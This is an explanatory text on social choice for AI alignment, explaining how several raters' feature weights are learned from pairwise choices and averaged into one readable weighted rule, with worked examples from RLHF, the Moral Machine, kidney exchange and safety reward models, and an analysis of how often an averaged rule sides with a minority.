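# Combining several raters' preferences into one readable weighted rule

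## Raters, features and the two kinds of weight

A weighted rule gives each property of an option a number, positive if the property counts in the option's favour and negative if it counts against. The rule multiplies the amount of each property by its number, adds up the products, and ranks the options from highest total to lowest. Researchers have studied such rules for allocating donated kidneys, sending surplus food to charities, and ranking the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The rules are attractive because anyone can read them. As Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues point out in *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), a fixed weighted rule makes explicit which numbers will apply in every case.

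Someone has to choose the numbers, and the people a system serves will want different ones. Turning their wishes into a single rule is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

### Where the judgments come from, and why they conflict

Developers of language models rarely write down what a good answer is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. Developers therefore collect verdicts on concrete examples. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. This procedure is called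 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that input from a broad group is fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more likely to lead to a widely accepted result. They start from the stakeholder population, which is everyone the system will affect and whose preferences should ideally count. Asking all of them is usually impossible, so developers query a smaller group, often workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The raters may also be a system's principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts. Partners in a firm who share one AI assistant, for example, also need to combine their preferences, though on a smaller scale.

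When two raters pick different answers, one of them may have made a mistake. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish such errors from human label variation. An error is a label with no valid reason behind it, such as one caused by a careless click, a misread instruction or an interface fault. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce errors. Variation occurs when two careful people read the same two answers and want different things. Training cannot remove this variation, and Xu et al. think it should not. They concede that errors and variation are hard to tell apart in practice.

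*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes behind two public datasets that had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, raters diverged on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each of 12,000 pairs, they diverged on 24%. The researchers left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, so every conflict involved at least one clear preference. They then sorted samples of the conflicts by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Differing tastes in length and level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref conflicts and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the answers, which one rater may catch and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24%. Other conflicts concerned whether the system should have refused a request,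 or how it should have worded the refusal. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to sort the conflicts (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are rough, but taste was clearly more common than error as a cause in both datasets.

Raters within a single country also differ in their preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each. Three answers were hand-picked to differ in values, with one at each pole of a dimension such as traditional versus secular and one in between. The fourth was a language model's default answer. Preferences varied widely within all five countries. For instance, when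 a user is struggling with a loss, some people would like a chatbot to mention the support of faith, while others would like a secular reply about healing taking time. Neither group seems to be wrong. Because the survey used answers chosen to bring out such differences, it shows that they exist but not how often they would arise with ordinary pairs of answers.

### Options, features and scores

An option is anything that raters can compare. For language models, Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, treat a prompt and an answer together as one option, because the finished rule has to score any answer to any prompt. Voters in an election can rank every candidate on a short, fixed list, but raters see only a small sample from an unlimited set of options. Different raters may see different samples, and the rule must also score options that no rater has seen.

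A feature is a measurable property of an option, and an option with *d* features becomes a list of *d* numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d). Once the rule has a weight for each feature, it can score new options as easily as old ones. The feature lists in the literature are short. Baharav and colleagues use data on food donation (7 features), kidney allocation (8) and the dilemmas of self-driving cars (24). To score a language model's answers, researchers first have to turn the text into numbers. They now usually use another language model for this, and any errors it makes carry over into the scores. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used one model to propose features and a second to apply the resulting 24 to about 15,000 comparisons. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses five dimensions (style, tone, harmlessness, background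 knowledge and informativeness) with five sub-features under each, including clarity and conciseness.

A rater's feature weights are a second list of the same length, θ = (θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_d), which holds how much each feature adds to an option's score or takes from it. The score is the weighted sum

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d,

which mathematicians call the inner product or dot product of θ and x. The rater prefers option *a* to option *b* when *a* has the higher score. Only the difference between the two options matters, so any feature that they share in equal measure drops out of the comparison.

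Most reward models in use are large neural networks, but they are closer to weighted rules than they look. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that one can picture such a network as a long first stage, which converts text into a list of numbers, and a final step, which takes a weighted sum of that list. If the first stage is frozen and its outputs are treated as features, the reward model is a weighted rule, so theorems about weighted sums are relevant to RLHF. But a rule is readable only if its features are, and nobody has named these, so a reader learns nothing from knowing that number 212 has a weight of 0.3.

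### Feature weights and rater weights

The word "weight" has two meanings in this subject, and most of the results make no sense if the two are confused. Feature weights, θ, describe what a rater wants. There is one per feature, and they may be negative. A rater weight, α, is the share that one rater, or one group of like-minded raters, has in the collective rule. Rater weights are never negative and add up to 1. The terms used in the literature do little to distinguish the two kinds. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses "annotator weights" for each person's θ, while Baharav and colleagues use "voter weights" for α.

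A profile is the complete list of the raters' weight vectors and their shares. In the simplest case, every rater counts equally, so each of *n* raters has α = 1/*n* and a group's α is its fraction of the population.

In this small example profile, an AI system's answers differ in two features, detail and caution. Zero stands for a typical answer, positive numbers for more than usual and negative numbers for less. A majority of 70% has feature weights (1, 0), so these raters want detail and are indifferent to caution. A minority of 30% has feature weights (−0.5, 0.87). These raters want caution and mildly dislike detail, and they welcome one more unit of detail only if it comes with at least 0.57 more units of caution. So α is 0.7 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority. The set-up follows Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), who also assume two groups with no internal differences in *Moral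 Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. They acknowledge that real groups do have internal differences, and make the assumption to isolate the effect of merging.

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a cold remedy. One answer covers ingredients, doses and timing at length but gives hardly any warning, so its feature values are 0.8 for detail and −0.2 for caution. Another is two sentences long and recommends asking a pharmacist, so its values are −0.4 for detail and 0.6 for caution. The majority scores the long answer at 1 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.2) = 0.8 and the short one at 1 × (−0.4) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.4. The minority scores the long answer at −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × (−0.2) = −0.57 and the short one at −0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.87 × 0.6 = 0.72. The two groups rank the answers in opposite orders, so this is a disputed pair. Adding a paragraph to the long answer on who should avoid the combination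 would raise its caution value, which affects only the minority's score because the majority gives caution a weight of 0.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Short | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.72 |
| Long, with warnings | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Both groups rank the version with warnings above the plain long answer. The majority likes its extra detail, and the minority likes its extra caution more than it dislikes the detail. The groups disagree again about whether that version is better than the short answer.

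Each group's feature weights can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with detail on the horizontal axis and caution on the vertical one. The majority's arrow points right, and the minority's points up and to the left, 120 degrees from the majority's. The groups would rank options identically if the angle were 0 degrees and in reverse order if it were 180 degrees. For angles in between, Feffer and colleagues prove that the share of pairs the groups disagree on is the angle divided by 180 degrees, provided that the differences between options point in every direction equally often. At 120 degrees, that share is two-thirds.

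The length of a rater's arrow doesn't affect the ranking of the answers. Multiplying the majority's weights by ten, to (10, 0), makes every score ten times as large but leaves the order unchanged. Any positive multiple preserves the order, and a negative one reverses it. Researchers therefore usually scale every vector to length 1, as here, where 0.5² + 0.87² is about 1. Scaling also stops raters from gaining influence over an average by using bigger numbers. However, a vector of length 1 can't record how strongly a rater feels overall, only how the features trade off against each other. Its direction also depends on the units. Measuring answer length in words instead of pages requires a smaller weight on length, so two raters' arrows are comparable only if both use the same scales.

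Real raters seldom disagree as much as these two groups. Baharav and colleagues report average angles between pairs of raters of 21 degrees for the self-driving-car data, 62 for food donation and 57 for kidneys. Only the kidney data contain any pair more than 120 degrees apart (the widest is 147). None of these raters was judging a chatbot. The example is deliberately hard because the methods of merging views differ most when raters disagree most.

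### Three routes to one rule

Suppose 100 raters, split 70 to 30 between the views above, each make 20 comparisons. Baharav and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the resulting 2,000 judgments.

The standard practice in RLHF is to pool all 2,000 judgments and fit one reward model to them, regardless of who made which judgment. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a single truth. If the conflicts are real, fitting the model still settles them, by a voting rule that nobody openly chose. Conitzer and colleagues call this a "rather intransparent" form of aggregation. Many datasets lose the disagreement even earlier, by keeping only one label per pair. Xu and colleagues find that the major public datasets either had a single annotator or reduced several annotators' labels to a consensus.

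*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes virtual democracy as learning a model of each person's preferences and feeding the predicted preferences into a voting rule. The 100 raters become 100 models, which cast predicted votes on each new case. Freedman has built a version for language models. The system drafts a varied set of candidate answers, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and an instant-runoff election picks the winner. Freedman chose instant runoff because language models tend to produce clusters of near-identical answers, which can split the support of like-minded jurors under other voting rules. The demonstration used simulated annotators with historical value profiles, so it shows that the system can run but not whether living people would accept its decisions. One can inspect every vote afterwards, but virtual democracy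 does not provide a single list of feature weights for predicting how the next case will be decided.

Merging the weights produces a single collective vector. The developers learn each rater's θ and combine the 100 vectors once, and the result ranks every future batch of options. The best-known attempt used the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) drew on 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Feffer and colleagues describe the method as inferring a preference vector for each participant and averaging the vectors. Other researchers class the same work as virtual democracy, with some justification, because it also begins with a model of each voter. The difference is that virtual democracy combines preferences anew in each case instead of once in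 advance.

A fixed combined rule makes the same trade-offs every time, so a group that loses today may keep losing. This cumulative effect is Baharav and colleagues' central worry. They still study merging, partly because they regard it as the best case, since it uses the richest information about each person. If no good collective rule exists even when every rater's θ is known exactly, nobody should expect to find one by pooling. In practice, θ has to be estimated, and 14 comparisons are few for estimating 24 feature weights.

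## Learning one rater's weights and reading them

Raters choose between options, and researchers infer the feature weights that best explain those choices. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* did this separately for each of the 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine data, then merged the results into one model that could pick an option in a new dilemma.

### From choices to weights

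If the model assumed that raters always pick the option with the higher score, a single slip could leave no weights at all that fit their answers. Statistical models of choice therefore leave room for chance. The Moral Machine researchers used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that an option's appeal to a rater varies from moment to moment around a typical value, and that this typical value is the weighted sum of the option's features. The variation follows a bell curve of the same width for every option. The rater picks whichever option appeals more at the time, so the chance of choosing *a* over *b* is

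P(*a* over *b*) = Φ(θ · (*a* − *b*)),

where Φ is a standard function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 2 gives 98%.

In the ibuprofen example, the long answer has 1.2 more detail than the short one and 0.8 less caution. A majority rater, with weights (1, 0), scores the long answer 1.2 higher and so should choose it about 88% of the time. A minority rater, with weights (−0.5, 0.87), scores it 1.3 lower and should choose it about 10% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which is more common in work on language models, works the same way but uses a slightly different curve, 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). With the same weights, it would give the majority rater a 77% chance of choosing the long answer.

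To estimate a rater's weights, a computer takes candidate weights, calculates how probable they make each of the rater's choices, and multiplies those probabilities together. It then searches for the weights that make the product largest, a method called maximum likelihood.

Suppose a new rater has made two choices: the long answer over the short one, and the long answer with warnings over the plain long answer. Weights of (1, 0) give these choices probabilities of 0.88 and 0.54, a product of 0.48. Weights of (0, 1) do much worse, at 0.15, because they make the first choice unlikely. Weights of (1, 0.5) reach 0.52, so some concern for caution improves the fit. With *n* choices, the computer maximises the sum of the logarithms,

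log Φ(θ · (x₁ − z₁)) + … + log Φ(θ · (x_n − z_n)),

where each *x* is the option that the rater chose and each *z* the one that the rater turned down. This sum has no false peaks, so a search that keeps going uphill can't get stuck below the top. That made it practical to fit over a million separate models.

Two choices, however, are far too few to learn the weights from. In the example, weights of (10, 10) make both choices almost certain, and (100, 100) fits even better. Lengthening the weight vector doesn't change how the rule ranks options, but in this model it makes choices more predictable. So if some weights reproduce every answer, scaling them up always improves the fit. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and about 14 comparisons per person, so many quite different weight vectors will usually reproduce all of a person's answers, and the answers don't determine which is right.

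The researchers used simulated voters, whose true weights they knew, to measure the effect of short questionnaires. In one test with 20 voters, 10 features and five options per case, the learned weights gave the same winner as the true weights in 84.3% of cases when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and in 92.4% when each had made 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The researchers acknowledge that 14 comparisons may not be enough for accurate individual models.

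They also point to two remedies. One is to ask more questions. In a food donation project where many participants answered up to 100 questions, the individual models predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The other is to assume that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model can also draw on other people's answers. This improved predictions on the Moral Machine data, but it pulls the estimated weights of people who have given few answers towards typical values, which is a drawback if the purpose is to record how people differ.

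### One model for 1.3 million people

A car with failed brakes has no time to evaluate a million models, so the researchers summarised them in advance by averaging their weight vectors. Ideally, they wanted a single model that would reproduce the population's whole spread of rankings for any set of options, but they found no straightforward way to compute one. They aimed instead for a model whose scores stay as close as possible to the average of everyone's scores, and proved that averaging the weights achieves this. In a new dilemma, the system scores each option with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score. The next section discusses whether an average is fair to minorities.

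The paper's main theorem connects this calculation to voting. The summary model includes chance, so it produces each possible ranking of the options with some probability. One can treat these rankings as the ballots of an imaginary electorate, in which the share of voters with each ranking equals its probability. The theorem covers any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up on someone's ballot. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. Under every such rule, the option with the highest typical score wins, though it may tie with others.

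The proof compares ballots in pairs. Suppose option *a* has a higher typical score than option *b*. Take any ranking that puts *a* above *b*, and a second ranking that is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. Because *a*'s bell curve is centred higher, the first ranking is at least as common as the second. Now suppose a voting rule elects *b* and rejects *a*. Swapping *a* and *b* on the surplus ballots that favour *a* only raises *b* and lowers *a*, so *b* should still win. But the new set of ballots is the old one with the two names exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike would have to elect *a* and reject *b*. This contradiction shows that no rule can elect *b* and reject *a* if it treats options alike and never makes a winner lose by ranking it higher.

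Engineers can therefore skip the vote and compute scores, without deciding which voting rule is best. But the result is weaker than it may sound, because the imaginary electorate consists of random draws from one averaged model. The 1.3 million original models have different weights, and a population with distinct camps may not have the pairing that the proof relies on. The researchers note that their theory would not apply if the summary were a mixture of several models. Voting rules can still disagree about what the actual population wants, but the averaging removes that disagreement before the theorem is applied.

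To see how much the averaging lost, the researchers ran 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the summary's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and in 95.1% with ten. This shows that one averaged model can stand in for a vote among the learned models, but not that the learned models are right, since any errors in them affect both sides of the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test cases. Agreement was high partly because the self-driving-car raters whom Baharav and colleagues studied had fairly similar weights, and most reasonable summaries will do well when raters are that similar.

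### What the numbers mean

People call weighted rules interpretable for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. The formula is simple enough to work through by hand. The features may be familiar, such as age or number of children. A reader may also be able to tell correctly from a weight what the raters value. This last property matters most for deciding whether to accept a rule, and it can fail even when the formula and features are clear.

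In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm decides who swaps with whom. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to use public opinion to break ties between equally good sets of swaps. They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk which attributes of patients a policy ought to consider. The three most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each attribute two possible values, which made eight patient profiles, and asked another 289 workers to judge all 28 pairs of profiles. From the resulting 8,092 choices they estimated one score per profile with the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, the chance of choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is p_i / (p_i + p_j), where the *p*s are the scores. This is the same model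 as before, except that each *p* is the exponential of the earlier kind of score, so taking its logarithm gives the earlier kind.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score (p) | Logarithm of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 1.000 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 0.070 | −2.66 |
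| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | −3.73 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | −5.89 |

The scores in the first two rows measure how often people prefer one patient to the other, not how strongly. Under these scores, a randomly chosen worker would pick the healthy young patient over the one who has had skin cancer about 81% of the time, which is odds of roughly four to one. Freedman and colleagues explicitly reject the reading that the first patient therefore matters four times as much. If every worker thought the first patient slightly more deserving, all of them would choose that patient and the estimated ratio would grow without limit. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* makes the same point as a criticism of the kidney study. If people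 prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, their scores have a ratio of nine to one, but the young patient's life isn't nine times as valuable to society.

The misreading would matter in practice if an algorithm used the scores to decide whether two patients of one type should come before three of another. Freedman and colleagues thought this inappropriate, because their workers had never compared groups of different sizes. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose among solutions of that size. They then tested whether the gaps between scores mattered by replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. Over 20 simulations of five years each, the two sets of scores led to very similar matches. Using either set instead of none did make a difference. Patients with the top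 profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one, and the scores mainly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

In kidney exchanges, the order of the weights matters more than their sizes because each whole profile has its own score and the algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. This doesn't carry over to weighted rules in general. When the weights belong to features, their sizes decide the outcome whenever features conflict. For example, two raters who weight detail and caution at (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.9) both put detail first. But if one answer has 0.7 units more detail than another and 1 unit less caution, the first rater prefers it and the second prefers the other answer.

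The kidney scores also give a rough test of whether a weighted sum describes people's choices. If it does, each attribute should lower the logarithm by about the same amount whatever the patient's other attributes are. Being 70 instead of 30 lowers it by 2.2 to 2.7, heavy drinking by 1.8 to 2.3, and skin cancer by 1.1 to 1.4. These amounts vary, but fixed weights of −2.4, −2 and −1.25 would still put all eight profiles in the right order. The test is easy to pass because there are only three attributes with two values each. It also uses the pooled choices of 289 people, who may individually have followed quite different rules.

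### Correlated and missing features

A weight describes what a feature adds when all the other features stay the same, but some features in the Moral Machine data can't change alone. Twenty of them count characters of different types, such as men, pregnant women, doctors and dogs, and another is the total of those twenty counts. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from each of the other twenty weights wouldn't change any option's score. So a rule could have a negative weight on doctors and still favour saving them. Only the sum of the weights on doctors and on the total has a definite meaning.

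Most correlations are less extreme, but they cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose nearly all the detailed answers in a set of comparisons are also cautious. We can then learn from the rater's choices how much the rater likes detail and caution together, but very little about how much each matters separately. The weights may predict the rater's choices well on similar answers but fail when a language model starts to write detailed answers without any caution, which is likely if the rule is used to train it.

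Features that are absent from the list can affect the weights too. In the kidney study, age has the largest effect of the three attributes. Some workers may have thought that younger people deserve priority simply for being younger. Others may have reasoned that a 30-year-old will get more years of use from a kidney, which the profiles didn't mention. The weight on age covers both reasons, and these data can't be used to separate them. The two reasons would conflict for a young patient with a short life expectancy, and the rule could then go against what the second group wanted.

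Researchers also leave out some features deliberately. Freedman and colleagues excluded race so that the algorithm couldn't learn to use it, but warned that subtler biases might remain. By contrast, the Moral Machine includes gender and profession, which many people would not want a car to consider, but leaves out the probability and severity of injury, which most people probably would. The paper concedes that the selection is open to dispute. Anyone can read the resulting weights, but they cover only the features that the designers chose to include.

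### Do people give the same answer twice?

Learning a rater's weights assumes that the rater's preferences are stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the layout rearranged to make them harder to recognise. The larger of the two studies described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and degree of obesity. The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated pair, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

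Stability was above 99% on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on the three where people disagreed with each other. Some participants gave the same answer every time, others came close to an even split, and only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

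Close calls explain more of the changes in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted feature weights for each participant and found that, on the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43). The Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry models both predict this, because a rater whose scores for two options are nearly equal should choose each about half the time. The finding is therefore less damaging to weighted rules than it may appear. The person may also be indifferent between the two patients, in which case switching is consistent, though the researchers point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

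These models do not allow the weights to shift from one day to the next. To look for such shifts, the researchers trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two sessions of the same person led to the same prediction, over all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. With a linear model, the predictions matched 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 77.7% for models of two different people. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without exception. Models trained on different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed only 89.3% of the time, because 60 comparisons are not enough to recover the rule exactly.

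Boerstler and colleagues conclude that participants probably changed how they made decisions between sessions, and they are surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. Both the conclusion and the surprise seem too strong for the evidence. The simulated participants made no random errors, so the gap of about seven points between them and the real ones could come as easily from inconsistent answers to close choices as from changed weights. The comparison between people also used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used models fitted to one session each. Models fitted to less data are noisier, so this difference makes people look less consistent with themselves than they are. The samples were also small and concentrated in the United States, and no participant had a stake in the result.

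The wavering is still a practical problem, because the pairs that reveal the most about a rater's weights are the hard ones, where answers are least reliable. Easy pairs reveal little, since many different weights would lead to the same choice. Active learning methods, which choose each new question based on the answers so far, tend to pick hard pairs to save raters' time. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well these methods work depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's answers vary. Asking some hard questions more than once, on different days, would at least show how far to trust the weights.

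Some people may not add up features at all. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used qualitative methods to look for aspects of kidney decisions that AI models underrepresent. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds on people's own accounts of the rules they follow. Its models learn how each person first edits the features and then combines them. For example, someone might care whether a patient has any dependants but not how many, which a plain weight on the number of dependants cannot express.

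The same paper offers some of the best evidence on whether readable models are less accurate. On real and simulated kidney choices, its models were at least as accurate as every alternative the researchers tried, including neural networks and random forests, which are hard to read. But there is reason to expect this result in kidney studies. The participants saw only a short list of attributes, so an opaque model had no other information to use. Free text contains much more information, and a handful of features may miss much of what raters respond to.

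### Weighted criteria and written principles

A weighted rule can be applied to text by scoring a language model's answers on safety criteria. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, chose ten criteria, such as avoiding discrimination, and had a language model score answers from 0 to 1 on each. They then trained a smaller model to produce the ten scores. Their method, ENCORE, combines the scores in a weighted sum and sets the weights without fitting them to human choices.

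ENCORE sets each criterion's weight from its entropy, which measures how evenly the criterion's scores are spread. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. Li and colleagues found that the higher a criterion's entropy, the less often its scores matched people's preferences between two answers. Across the ten criteria and about 70,000 pairs of answers, the correlation was −0.93. They therefore made each weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where *H* is the criterion's entropy, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. For two criteria with entropies of 1 and 2, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38.

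On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this rule chose the preferred answer 88.5% of the time. Equal weights reached 85.5%, and a small neural network that adjusted the weights for each answer reached 86.0%. The best conventional reward model built on the same language model, which gives only an overall score, reached 82.7%. The readable rule was therefore the most accurate of the four here, but most of its lead over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where it scored 91.9% and equal weights scored 79.4%. Only the last step is readable, since a neural network with eight billion parameters still produces the ten scores.

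ENCORE's weights are also easy to misread. They measure how concentrated a language model's scores are on each criterion, not how much each kind of safety matters. Li and colleagues suggest that high-entropy criteria resemble random guessing. That may be true of their ten criteria, but a criterion on which answers range evenly from terrible to excellent would also have high entropy, and it would be useful. Their supporting theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes the point in question, that a criterion with maximal entropy fails to rate the better answer higher. ENCORE would also give a low weight to a criterion people cared deeply about if the model happened to score it erratically.

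Other researchers express preferences as plain-language principles instead of numbers. Inverse Constitutional AI takes a set of choices between answers and writes principles that would explain them. *Democratic ICAI* argues that this method misses much of what goes into complex decisions because it explains each choice in a single pass. In its own version, several personas debate why one answer might be better than the other, and the method derives principles from their competing reasons. A language model or a decision tree then uses these principles to judge new pairs. In experiments on creative writing, the paper reports that this version captured people's preferences in more detail than the original method did. The method is democratic in that it uses several arguments, but these come from personas rather than the people who made the choices, so a persuasive reason may not be one that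 any of those people actually had.

Principles in words are easier to understand than weights, but they usually leave out how to trade them off against each other. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. Two annotators can follow all three principles and still disagree, because one who puts accuracy first will prefer an answer that lists the possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, while one who puts calm first will prefer an answer that tells the user to relax and get enough sleep. Buyl and colleagues report that annotators had excessive freedom to set such priorities, and often used it arbitrarily, in the two safety datasets that Li and colleagues used to measure the accuracy of their criteria.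 A weighted rule at least makes its trade-offs explicit, so raters who disagree with them can point to the number they would change.

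## Averaging the raters' weights

The arithmetic mean rule multiplies each rater's feature weights by that rater's share and adds up the results:

θ_C = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_nθ_n,

where θ_C is the collective weight vector. In the example with detail and caution, 70% of raters have weights (1, 0) and 30% have (−0.5, 0.87). The collective weight on detail is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55, and the weight on caution is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26. This rule scores the long ibuprofen answer at 0.39 and the short one at −0.06, so the majority gets its way on that pair.

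Baharav and colleagues call the arithmetic mean the default, and remark that the few papers that merge weights directly use it without examining the choice. One good argument for the mean is that averaging the weights also averages the raters' scores, so if every rater scores one option above another, the rule does too. Another comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite in support of weighted sums in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If society's preferences over risky prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine how much each person counts. It also does not support scaling every vector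 to length 1 before averaging, which discards how strongly each person feels.

None of these arguments says how often each rater gets their way.

### How often two rules agree

Feffer and colleagues studied that question with their two uniform groups, a majority and a minority. They assume that options come from a spherically symmetric distribution, so the chance of meeting an option depends on its distance from the centre but not on its direction. With two features, a plot of the options would be a round cloud. The difference between two randomly chosen options is then equally likely to point in any direction.

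This is enough to calculate how often two raters agree. A rater with weights θ prefers option x to option y when the difference x − y points less than 90 degrees away from θ. A line through the origin, at right angles to θ, therefore separates the differences that the rater likes from those that the rater dislikes. A second rater, whose vector is at an angle φ to the first, has a dividing line turned by φ. The two lines cut the circle into four wedges. In two opposite wedges, each φ degrees wide, the raters rank the pair in opposite orders. Those wedges fill 2φ of the 360 degrees, so the raters disagree on φ/180 of all pairs, and their agreement rate is

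(180 − φ) / 180.

Raters at right angles agree half the time, as they would by chance. Feffer and colleagues state the formula for any number of features. With more than two features, only the part of the difference between options in the plane of the two raters' vectors affects their scores, and that part is still equally likely to point in any direction. Baharav and colleagues extend the formula from pairs to rankings of any length. A ranking of ten options contains 45 pairs, so groups 120 degrees apart should agree on 15 of them on average.

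Real options are rarely spread so evenly. Baharav and colleagues defend the assumption by citing features expressed as percentiles of independent quantities, but two such features would fill a square, not a circle. Correlated features are a bigger problem. Suppose all answers have the same length, so that each extra unit of detail removes a unit of caution. The two groups would then disagree on every pair. The averaged rule adds 0.55 for the extra detail and subtracts 0.26 for the lost caution, so it would follow the majority every time.

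### The minority's share of disputes

With evenly spread options, the minority does better than that, but its influence is still smaller than its share of the raters. The averaged vector (0.55, 0.26) is 25.3 degrees from the majority's vector and 94.7 degrees from the minority's. By the formula, the rule agrees with the majority on 86% of pairs and with the minority on 47%. Both figures include the third of pairs on which the two groups agree.

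Feffer and colleagues therefore count only the pairs on which the two groups disagree. The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, so the rule matches both groups whenever they agree, and the minority wins whenever the rule departs from the majority. The fraction of disputed pairs that the minority wins is the angle between the majority's vector and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. In the example this is 25.3/120, or about 21%, although the minority makes up 30% of the raters.

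The shortfall depends on how far apart the groups are. For a minority of 30%, the same calculation gives:

| Angle between the groups | Angle from the majority to the average | Disputed pairs the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 60° | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 7.3° | 4.3% |
| 180° | 0° | 0% |

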